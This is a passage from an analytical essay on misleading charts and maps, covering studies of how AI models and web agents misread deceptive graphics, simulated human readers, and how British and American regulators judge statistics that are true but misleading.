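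A better test of belief is to see what an agent does after reading a chart. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built 140 pairs of web tasks for *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*. The two tasks in each pair differed only in the chart. In each task, an agent opened a page with a chart, made a decision from it and submitted a form. The form offered the right answer, the wrong answer suggested by the misleading chart, and an irrelevant option.

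The thirteen models completed an average of 77 per cent of the tasks with ordinary charts and 43 per cent with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with ordinary charts, at 87 per cent, but fell to 45 per cent with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with misleading charts, at 54 per cent. A model's success rate with ordinary charts had almost no correlation with the share of those successes it repeated when the charts were misleading.

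In Li and colleagues' tests, models succeeded with the ordinary chart but failed with the misleading one in 689 cases. In 616 of these (89 per cent), they chose the wrong answer that the misleading chart was designed to suggest. In Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues' tests, only about 30 per cent of new errors matched the intended wrong answer. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the questions on Li and colleagues' form had only two wrong options. But the models in that study chose the irrelevant option just 25 times, so they weren't picking at random.

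In one task, the agent had to find a city's largest source of water. On the misleading chart, groundwater had the tallest bar, but the printed figures were 29.8 per cent for groundwater and 41.2 per cent for surface water. Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater, then changed to surface water before submitting the form. A person might make and correct the same mistake, but Li and colleagues didn't test the tasks on people. They decided which option would be tempting from their own knowledge of misleading charts.

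A general warning to check the axes, labels and values raised six models' average success with misleading charts only slightly, from 41 to 46 per cent. In a separate test, a longer list of instructions led a GPT-5.4 agent to get 20 tasks right that it had previously got wrong, but also to get 17 wrong that it had previously got right.

These failures matter even if people would make different ones, because an agent that misreads a chart can harm its user by acting on the mistake. Publishers who expect AI agents among their readers therefore have a reason to test their graphics on agents as well as on people.

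### What models make of maps

Most of this research is about charts rather than maps. Li and colleagues included 13 pairs of choropleth maps, and Mahbub and colleagues included 100 pairs in 2026, all with faulty colours.

*MapIQ* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on well-designed maps of the United States. On choropleth maps, the models averaged 45 per cent, while two expert map readers scored 93 per cent. The models did poorly even at matching a state's shade to the legend, which the experts almost always got right. A model that misreads good maps this often is a poor detector of bad ones, because its ordinary mistakes would obscure any effect of the design.

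The researchers also varied the design of 36 maps. Of 15 changes, using light shades for high values hurt both models' performance the most. Removing the legend raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on choropleth maps by about 7 points, perhaps because the prompt then explained that darker meant higher. The researchers didn't test deliberately misleading maps, which they list as a limitation. They also suspect that models sometimes use what they already know about a subject instead of the map. That would be a serious fault in a model standing in for a human reader, since a model that knows which states have high crime rates might answer correctly whatever the map showed.

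Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI-Friendly Cartography*, tested newer models on 5,760 choropleth maps, each showing 20 to 50 counties or similar areas. They varied the hue, the contrast and the order of the colours. To vary the order, they assigned the same shades to the classes at random, so a darker shade did not necessarily mean a higher value. The legend remained correct.

Most of the 21 models did substantially worse when the shades were in a jumbled order, especially at comparing or ranking areas. The researchers had expected the order to matter less to models than to people, because models process an image as small patches and might need only to tell the shades apart. Lower contrast also worsened the models' results, while hue made little difference.

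Six geography students answered a sample of the same questions. Their average score fell from 95.7 per cent with ordered colours to 91.7 per cent with jumbled ones. One student's score fell by 13 points, more than the other five students' changes put together. Models and people both did worse when the colours were out of order, but the effect on people was small in this group. Specialists with time to consult the legend may also do better than the public. The study can't show whether a newspaper reader would misread a map that a model misreads.

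Colour is only one entry on Monmonier's list. None of these studies compares people with models on maps that mislead through their class breaks, areal units, cropping or missing places.

### Why a better chart reader may be a worse stand-in

Models are getting better at reading charts. In *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, Yang and Chen (2025) tested models on 107 questions from Verma and colleagues' collection, most of which GPT-4V had got wrong on every attempt. GPT-5 scored roughly 20 to 40 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, an intermediate model, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. On one of the simpler tests, GPT-5 consistently missed only one question, about a bar chart of cancer deaths. Its answer of 24 per cent was closer to the height of the bars than the official answer of 25 per cent.

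That precision is useful in an assistant, but it could make a model worse at simulating a human reader. People misread an upside-down axis because they assume up means more and don't check the labels. A model that always checks the labels will judge the chart harmless. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this in the 2026 deception study, where it scored only 0.18 on upside-down axes, a distortion that had fooled most of the students.

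Yang and Chen didn't compare GPT-5's errors with people's, so this is an inference from their results. *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025) supports it, listing as one limit of using models as study participants that they can outperform the people they replace. The web-agent results are some evidence against it, because models newer than GPT-5 still failed many tasks with misleading charts. GPT-5 also did poorly on the questions from the test of misleading charts. Better models may therefore keep making mistakes for some time, but that wouldn't mean their mistakes resemble people's.

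The causes of the mistakes can differ too. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces errors through the internal workings of several models. Some gave wrong coordinates for points on a chart even though the part that processes the image contained the right ones. The error arose as the information passed to the part that produces the answer. *Write, Rank, or Rate* (2025) cites research in which models had difficulty reproducing people's reactions to changes in a chart's layout and responded mainly to its topic instead.

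A model that reads charts perfectly could still be useful if testers asked it to predict people's answers, just as a good teacher who knows the right answer to a sum can guess which wrong answers the class will give. To find out whether a model can do this, researchers need to compare its predictions with people's actual answers.

### Simulated readers calibrated on people

*KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) made such a comparison for science news. Thirty students answered six questions on each of 30 research topics, read a news article, a scientific abstract or a social media post about it, and answered the questions again. Every question included "I do not know" as an option. The *knowledge gain* was the share of right answers after reading minus the share before.

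The researchers then built a simulated reader from a language model:

1. The model takes on one of five reader types, in the proportions found among the students.
2. It answers the questions from background knowledge.
3. It reads the text and writes a short note of what such a reader would remember.
4. It answers again from the note, without seeing the text, by giving a probability to each option, including "I do not know".
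5. A program draws one answer according to those probabilities.

The researchers adjusted the simulation until its mix of right, wrong and "don't know" answers resembled the students'. On a measure where 0 means an identical mix, the full simulation scored 0.02. A model that simply answered the questions scored 4.95, because it was right far more often than the students and never answered "don't know".

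The simulation did well on the answers as a whole, but the mismatch for individual questions was still 1.93, and the simulated gains correlated only weakly with the real ones, at about 0.26. When Soós and colleagues used the simulation to choose training articles for a news-writing model, people who read its articles answered 88 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 86 per cent for a rival system. The simulation had also ranked that model higher, but it didn't reliably predict which topics people would learn most about. The researchers therefore use it to screen drafts, not to replace human readers.

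An editor needs to know whether readers will misunderstand the map on the front page, not what percentage of maps they misunderstand on average. This simulation was bad at predicting individual cases like that. It also learned from students who read text, so its weaknesses may be different with pictures.

### The missing trial

To validate a simulated reader for maps, researchers would need to show people and models the same pairs of maps. Each pair would contain one fair map and one that used a device from Monmonier's list, such as cropping the map, omitting a town or choosing class breaks to suit an argument. Both people and models would answer questions about what the map suggests, with the option "I can't tell from this map".

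The researchers would calibrate the simulation on some of the misleading devices and test it on the others. Otherwise, it might only reproduce the finding that upside-down axes fool people, which a publisher could look up in Rho and colleagues' results. The simulation would have to predict people's errors better than a list of devices known to fool them, and it should agree with a group of readers almost as closely as two groups of readers agree with each other. Researchers would have to repeat at least part of the trial for each new model, since a model that reads maps differently may also simulate readers differently.

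Until someone runs this trial, using a simulated reader to flag misleading maps is safer than using one to approve maps. If it finds a false impression in a map, the publisher can pay to test that map with people. A map it doesn't flag may still mislead, and readers of a map about a landfill or an epidemic could act on it before anyone notices.

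## How regulators judge whether true figures mislead

Nobody has yet shown that an AI model can predict what readers of a map will believe, but regulators have long made this kind of prediction, usually without asking any readers. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation judges how politicians and public bodies use official figures, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges advertisements. Both consider the impression a claim is likely to leave and have objected to claims whose numbers were correct.

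The Office for Statistics Regulation is the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority and is independent of ministers. When it finds a misuse of figures, it writes to those responsible or makes a public statement, often asking for a change.

### Intention, audience or presentation

The Office developed its approach with the philosopher Jenny Saul, who had written a book on the difference between lying and misleading. The Office's paper *Misleadingness* (2020) considers three ways to judge a claim: by the speaker's intention and the importance of the matter, by what the audience understands, or by features of the presentation.

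If the Office went by intention and importance, it would respond most strongly to a deliberate claim on a major issue. It would do nothing if a justice minister got a figure for economic growth wrong in a television interview and never repeated it. It would respond publicly if the same minister called for an overhaul of the courts in a prepared speech that left out crucial figures. But officials would have to infer intention from circumstances, such as how much preparation went into the speech. They would also need to have already decided which claims mislead, because this approach only helps them decide how strongly to respond.

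Officials could judge a claim by the audience's understanding. They would ask whether it reflects the statistics fairly and, if not, whether a reasonable listener would think differently after hearing the full facts. In the Office's invented example, a minister says that the average court case took three weeks in 2010 and ten weeks in 2019, and concludes that the system is broken. But the earlier figure counts only time in court, while the later one includes adjournments. Measured the same way, the average was nine weeks in 2010 and ten in 2019, and a listener who learned this might no longer see a case for reform. This test is difficult to apply because officials would need to find out what listeners actually concluded, which the Office thought would take large surveys before and after every statement.

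Officials can look for features that have caused problems in earlier cases, such as truncated axes and overstated causes, without having to guess what anyone thinks. These features make a false belief more likely, but they don't prove that anyone holds one. The Office therefore decided to use them to spot problems, look for evidence about the audience where any existed, and weigh intention and importance when deciding how to respond.

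### Three versions of a definition

The Office stopped using intention as its test after only a year. Regulators and philosophers who discussed the paper agreed that deciding whether someone meant to mislead is difficult and subjective, and likely to cause needless controversy. In *Misleadingness* (2021), the Office chose to consider the likely effect on the audience instead, as Britain's advertising regulator already did. It still asks whether a claim was part of a prepared speech and whether the speaker has repeated it, but only to decide how much the matter deserves a response. Officials who work this way don't have to settle whether Georgia's misordered dates were deliberate or a sorting error.

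The Office has changed its definition twice. All three versions apply only to questions of significant public interest.

| Year | What the Office looks for | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | What "a reasonable person" is likely to believe | "The full statistical evidence" |
| 2021 | What "audiences" are likely to believe | "The relevant statistical evidence" |
| 2024 | What an otherwise accurate "descriptive statement" communicates | "The wider relevant statistical evidence" |

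The Office developed the 2024 version through work with Kyle Adams, a doctoral student who questioned whether a definition should depend on beliefs at all. *What does OSR think about misleadingness* gives the example of a statistic showing that offices with pink sticky notes have higher staff turnover. People who dislike turnover might conclude that offices should stop buying the notes, and people who think turnover is healthy might conclude that they should buy more. The statistic supports neither recommendation, so the Office now considers only factual claims, not claims about what should be done.

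The example is odd because both groups also believe that the notes cause the turnover, which the statistic doesn't show either. But the distinction is sound, and anyone who tests readers needs it too, as with the chart of Syrian refugees.

Adams also pointed out that the 2021 wording covered plain falsehoods. To distinguish misleading statements from false ones, the Office gives an example in which interest rates fell from March to April but stayed higher than at the start of the year. It would be accurate to say that rates fell from March to April, but saying that they "are falling" may mislead people, and saying that they are at an all-time low would be false.

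The definition no longer mentions what audiences believe, though the Office still uses the idea of a reasonable person to form and explain its judgements. The change makes less difference for charts than it seems to, because an official can compare a sentence with the evidence, but must first decide what people will take two bars without a caption to mean.

In late 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that "debt is falling". Debt had dipped as a share of the economy in the latest months, after statisticians revised the size of the economy upwards, and official forecasts showed a fall later in the decade. But in October it stood at 97.8 per cent, a record high. The Office judged, without citing a survey, that the average person would probably think that debt was already falling or that the government's decisions had lowered it. It found that neither was true.

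### What the risk factors are for

The 2021 paper lists eleven risk factors, none of them specific to maps. They include selectively chosen data points, a selectively chosen measure, poor-quality data, an unsuitable axis, an overstated causal claim and a missing source. The Office had just added two more: too much weight on recent data and too much weight on incomplete data. Georgia's case counts for the latest 14 days would have raised both concerns.

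Officials treat the risk factors as reasons to expect that people will believe something false. In 2019 the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, said that violent crime had doubled under the Conservatives. Police records showed roughly that trend, but a national survey of the public showed no significant change. The Office considers the survey more reliable for trends in most crimes, and it withdrew its quality mark from the police figures in 2014. In the case examples attached to *Misleadingness*, the Office identifies three risk factors: Corbyn had selected one measure, hadn't said which, and had used the weaker data. Because he made the claim in a prepared campaign speech, the Authority's chair wrote to him publicly.

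### A chart of nurses' pay

On 10 November 2022, after nurses voted on whether to strike, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) tweeted a line chart covering 2020/21 to 2022/23, headed "How Nurses' Pay Has Increased". In *Misleading DHSC chart on nurses' pay*, the MP Andrew Gwynne complained that the chart ignored inflation, then at 11.1 per cent, and that nurses' average pay had fallen by 8 per cent after inflation since 2010. He also objected that the axis didn't start at zero and that the slopes of the lines didn't match the figures. He believed the chart was deliberately misleading.

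Sir Robert Chote, the Authority's chair, rejected the complaint about inflation. In *Letter to Andrew Gwynne from Sir Robert Chote* (2022), he wrote that people could reasonably debate the measure and the period, but that the chart was "not in itself misleading in this regard".

The UK Statistics Authority upheld the complaint about how the chart was drawn. The axis began at around £20,000, which exaggerated the proportionate rise. The lines also seemed to have been drawn freehand, and suggested a bigger relative rise for newly qualified nurses than the data justified. The Authority didn't address in its letter whether anyone meant to mislead. In January 2023 the department published *Explanatory notes on nurses' pay Twitter graphic*, with a redrawn chart that had correct spacing and an axis starting at zero.

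A program could have found both faults that Chote upheld, one by reading the axis and the other by measuring the lines against the pay scales. Inflation is harder to judge, because a risk factor doesn't always make a chart misleading. The Office's list gives the use of "cash terms rather than real terms" as an example of a selected measure, yet Chote didn't consider it misleading here.

His decision is open to dispute, though. DHSC correctly argued that contracts and payslips state pay in cash terms, but the heading could still lead people to think that nurses were better off. Someone could have tested this by showing readers the chart and asking whether a nurse's pay bought more in 2022 than two years earlier, but neither side cited any such evidence.

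A similar chart reached a much larger audience in November 2025, when the Conservative Party posted a bar chart of new homes on X. It compared 221,409 homes in 2023/24, labelled as Conservative, with 208,600 in 2024/25, labelled as Labour. The second figure is about 6 per cent lower, but its bar was about half as tall. For the bar to be half as tall, the axis would have to start at about 196,000 (2 × 208,600 − 221,409).

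The Conservatives had also been in office for the first three months of the year labelled as Labour. A linter would catch the axis but not the label, because checking the label requires the date of the change of government. According to *2025/26 casework themes*, the Office told the party that the chart was misleading, but the party didn't change it. By then the post had more than 3.3 million views. The Office could do little more than give its opinion to BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, because political parties don't have to follow the Office's code. BBC Verify published a corrected chart.

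The Office sometimes judges a chart against the words beside it. In February 2023 the Treasury tweeted a bar chart of inflation with an axis that started at 8 per cent. The tweet also mentioned the government's aim of halving inflation that year. In *HM Treasury Chart on inflation*, the Office's director general, Ed Humpherson, objected that the axis exaggerated the fall, and said that marking the break in the axis wouldn't have fixed this. He also said that the target was off the bottom of the chart, so readers couldn't use the chart to see how far inflation still had to fall.

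### The net impression of an advertisement

American regulators have judged advertisements by their overall impression for longer. FTC (1983), a policy statement on deception, brought together the principles of earlier cases. The FTC considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived. It looks at the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, or, in the words of one court, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

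An advertiser can deceive people with true statements. The makers of Old Gold cigarettes advertised that tests by The Reader's Digest had found less nicotine in Old Gold than in any other well-known brand. Time described the magazine's praise as "microscopically small". In *P. Lorillard Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1950), the court said the agreed facts gave no basis for denying that Old Gold had the least nicotine of seven leading brands. The FTC had still ordered the company to stop advertising that its cigarettes contained less nicotine than its rivals', according to Lumen Learning's extract from the case. A truncated axis similarly exaggerates a small gap between two bars.

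Fine print often doesn't stop a headline from misleading. One advertisement by the manufacturer Litton had a headline about a survey of independent service technicians, and fine print disclosing that the survey covered only agencies authorised by Litton. The FTC held that the fine print didn't correct the headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. By that reasoning, the asterisk under Georgia's charts would have been a weak defence.

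### Which reader is reasonable

The FTC often works out what an advertisement implies by studying the advertisement itself. When the meaning is less clear, it requires outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys or copy tests, in which people see an advertisement and say what they took it to mean.

In one case, the commission's staff argued that shoppers in Alaska took a company's unmarked goods for the handmade work of Alaska Natives. The commissioners couldn't tell from looking at the goods what shoppers would assume, and they dismissed the complaint because the staff had no evidence of what shoppers thought. Many maps pose the same problem. An official can't tell by looking at a landfill plan whether a planning board will take an empty margin to mean that nobody lives there.

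Advertisers aren't responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC quotes an earlier ruling that a seller of "Danish pastry" doesn't deceive the few people who think it comes from Denmark. But the FTC does consider it deceptive to mislead "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers. If an ad is aimed at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC judges it by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

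This standard is hard to apply to graphics because it is unclear how large a minority must be to count. In Rho and colleagues' experiment, reversing the map colours led roughly an extra 13 per cent of readers to misread the map. A regulator could call them a significant minority, or call them careless for not checking the legend. The FTC's statement sets no percentage threshold, and two commissioners dissented from the statement as a whole.

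Officials at Britain's advertising regulator also use their own judgement, rather than statistics, to decide how the "average consumer" would typically react. This is quick, but officials may imagine different people and disagree, as Lisnic and colleagues' raters disagreed over COVID-19 charts.

Regulators can also spend years on a single case. In 2022 the FTC charged the software company Intuit with deceiving people by advertising TurboTax, its tax-preparation product, as free. One version was free, and the advertisements usually said it was for "simple tax returns", but most American taxpayers' returns don't qualify. The FTC's own judge found that the advertisements were likely to mislead a significant minority of consumers. In *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a federal appeals court cancelled the resulting order because deceptive advertising claims belong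 in federal court, not before an agency's judge. The ruling came four years after the complaint and did not decide whether the advertisements had misled anyone.

### From single cases to every chart

The Office is much faster, taking a median of 22 days to close a case in 2025/26, according to its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). But it considered only 167 cases that year. Its *Annual review of casework 2025/26* (2026) reports 19 public responses and 111 private ones, and classes 13 per cent of the cases, or about 22, as mainly about presentation. At 167 cases a year, the Office would need 60 years to judge 10,000 charts, and even at the 372 cases it received in its busiest recent year, it would need 27 years.

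More staff would solve only part of the problem. About half the cases came from members of the public, and BBC Verify alerted the Office to the chart of new homes. When a chatbot draws a map for one user, nobody else may see it, and a user who believes the map has no reason to complain. The Office also wouldn't normally examine a developer's plan for a local planning board, because the Office deals mainly with official statistics and questions of wide public interest.

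In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on the accuracy of AI systems, after an executive order directed it to address state laws that require changes to models' "truthful outputs". The law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's view that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at "truthful and accurate outputs". Under the policy, a company that steers its system towards other aims without adequate disclaimers would be likely to deceive them. The policy might therefore cover a system designed to draw slanted maps. It would be much harder to apply to a model that used the default class breaks, because nobody steered it.

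EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the proposal would make the government the "arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate", violating the constitutional right to free speech.

British law gives regulators more freedom to act. Humpherson's *Whose line is it anyway* describes a case in which the broadcaster GB News compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people using official figures that came with a warning against using the raw data to estimate how well vaccines work. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, took action, and the High Court upheld its right to insist that broadcasters do not misuse statistics "so as to mislead".

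AI developers can set rules that apply to every chart a model draws. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models sets high standards of honesty, and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce anything deceptive. The constitution lists essays, code and summaries among its examples of what Claude produces, but not charts or maps. Most AI-made maps worth a design check start as code, however. Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user tells it to do. By that principle, a misleading map that nobody requested is worse than one drawn to a campaigner's instructions.

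But deceiving someone usually means misleading them on purpose, and a model that shades counties by total population by default isn't doing it to mislead. A rule against deception may therefore miss what Monmonier considers the most common fault, which is much the same reason the Office stopped judging intention. A developer could instead tell its models to consider what a reasonable reader would conclude from each map, but it would have to test whether they did so, because a standing instruction made no difference in Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues' trials.
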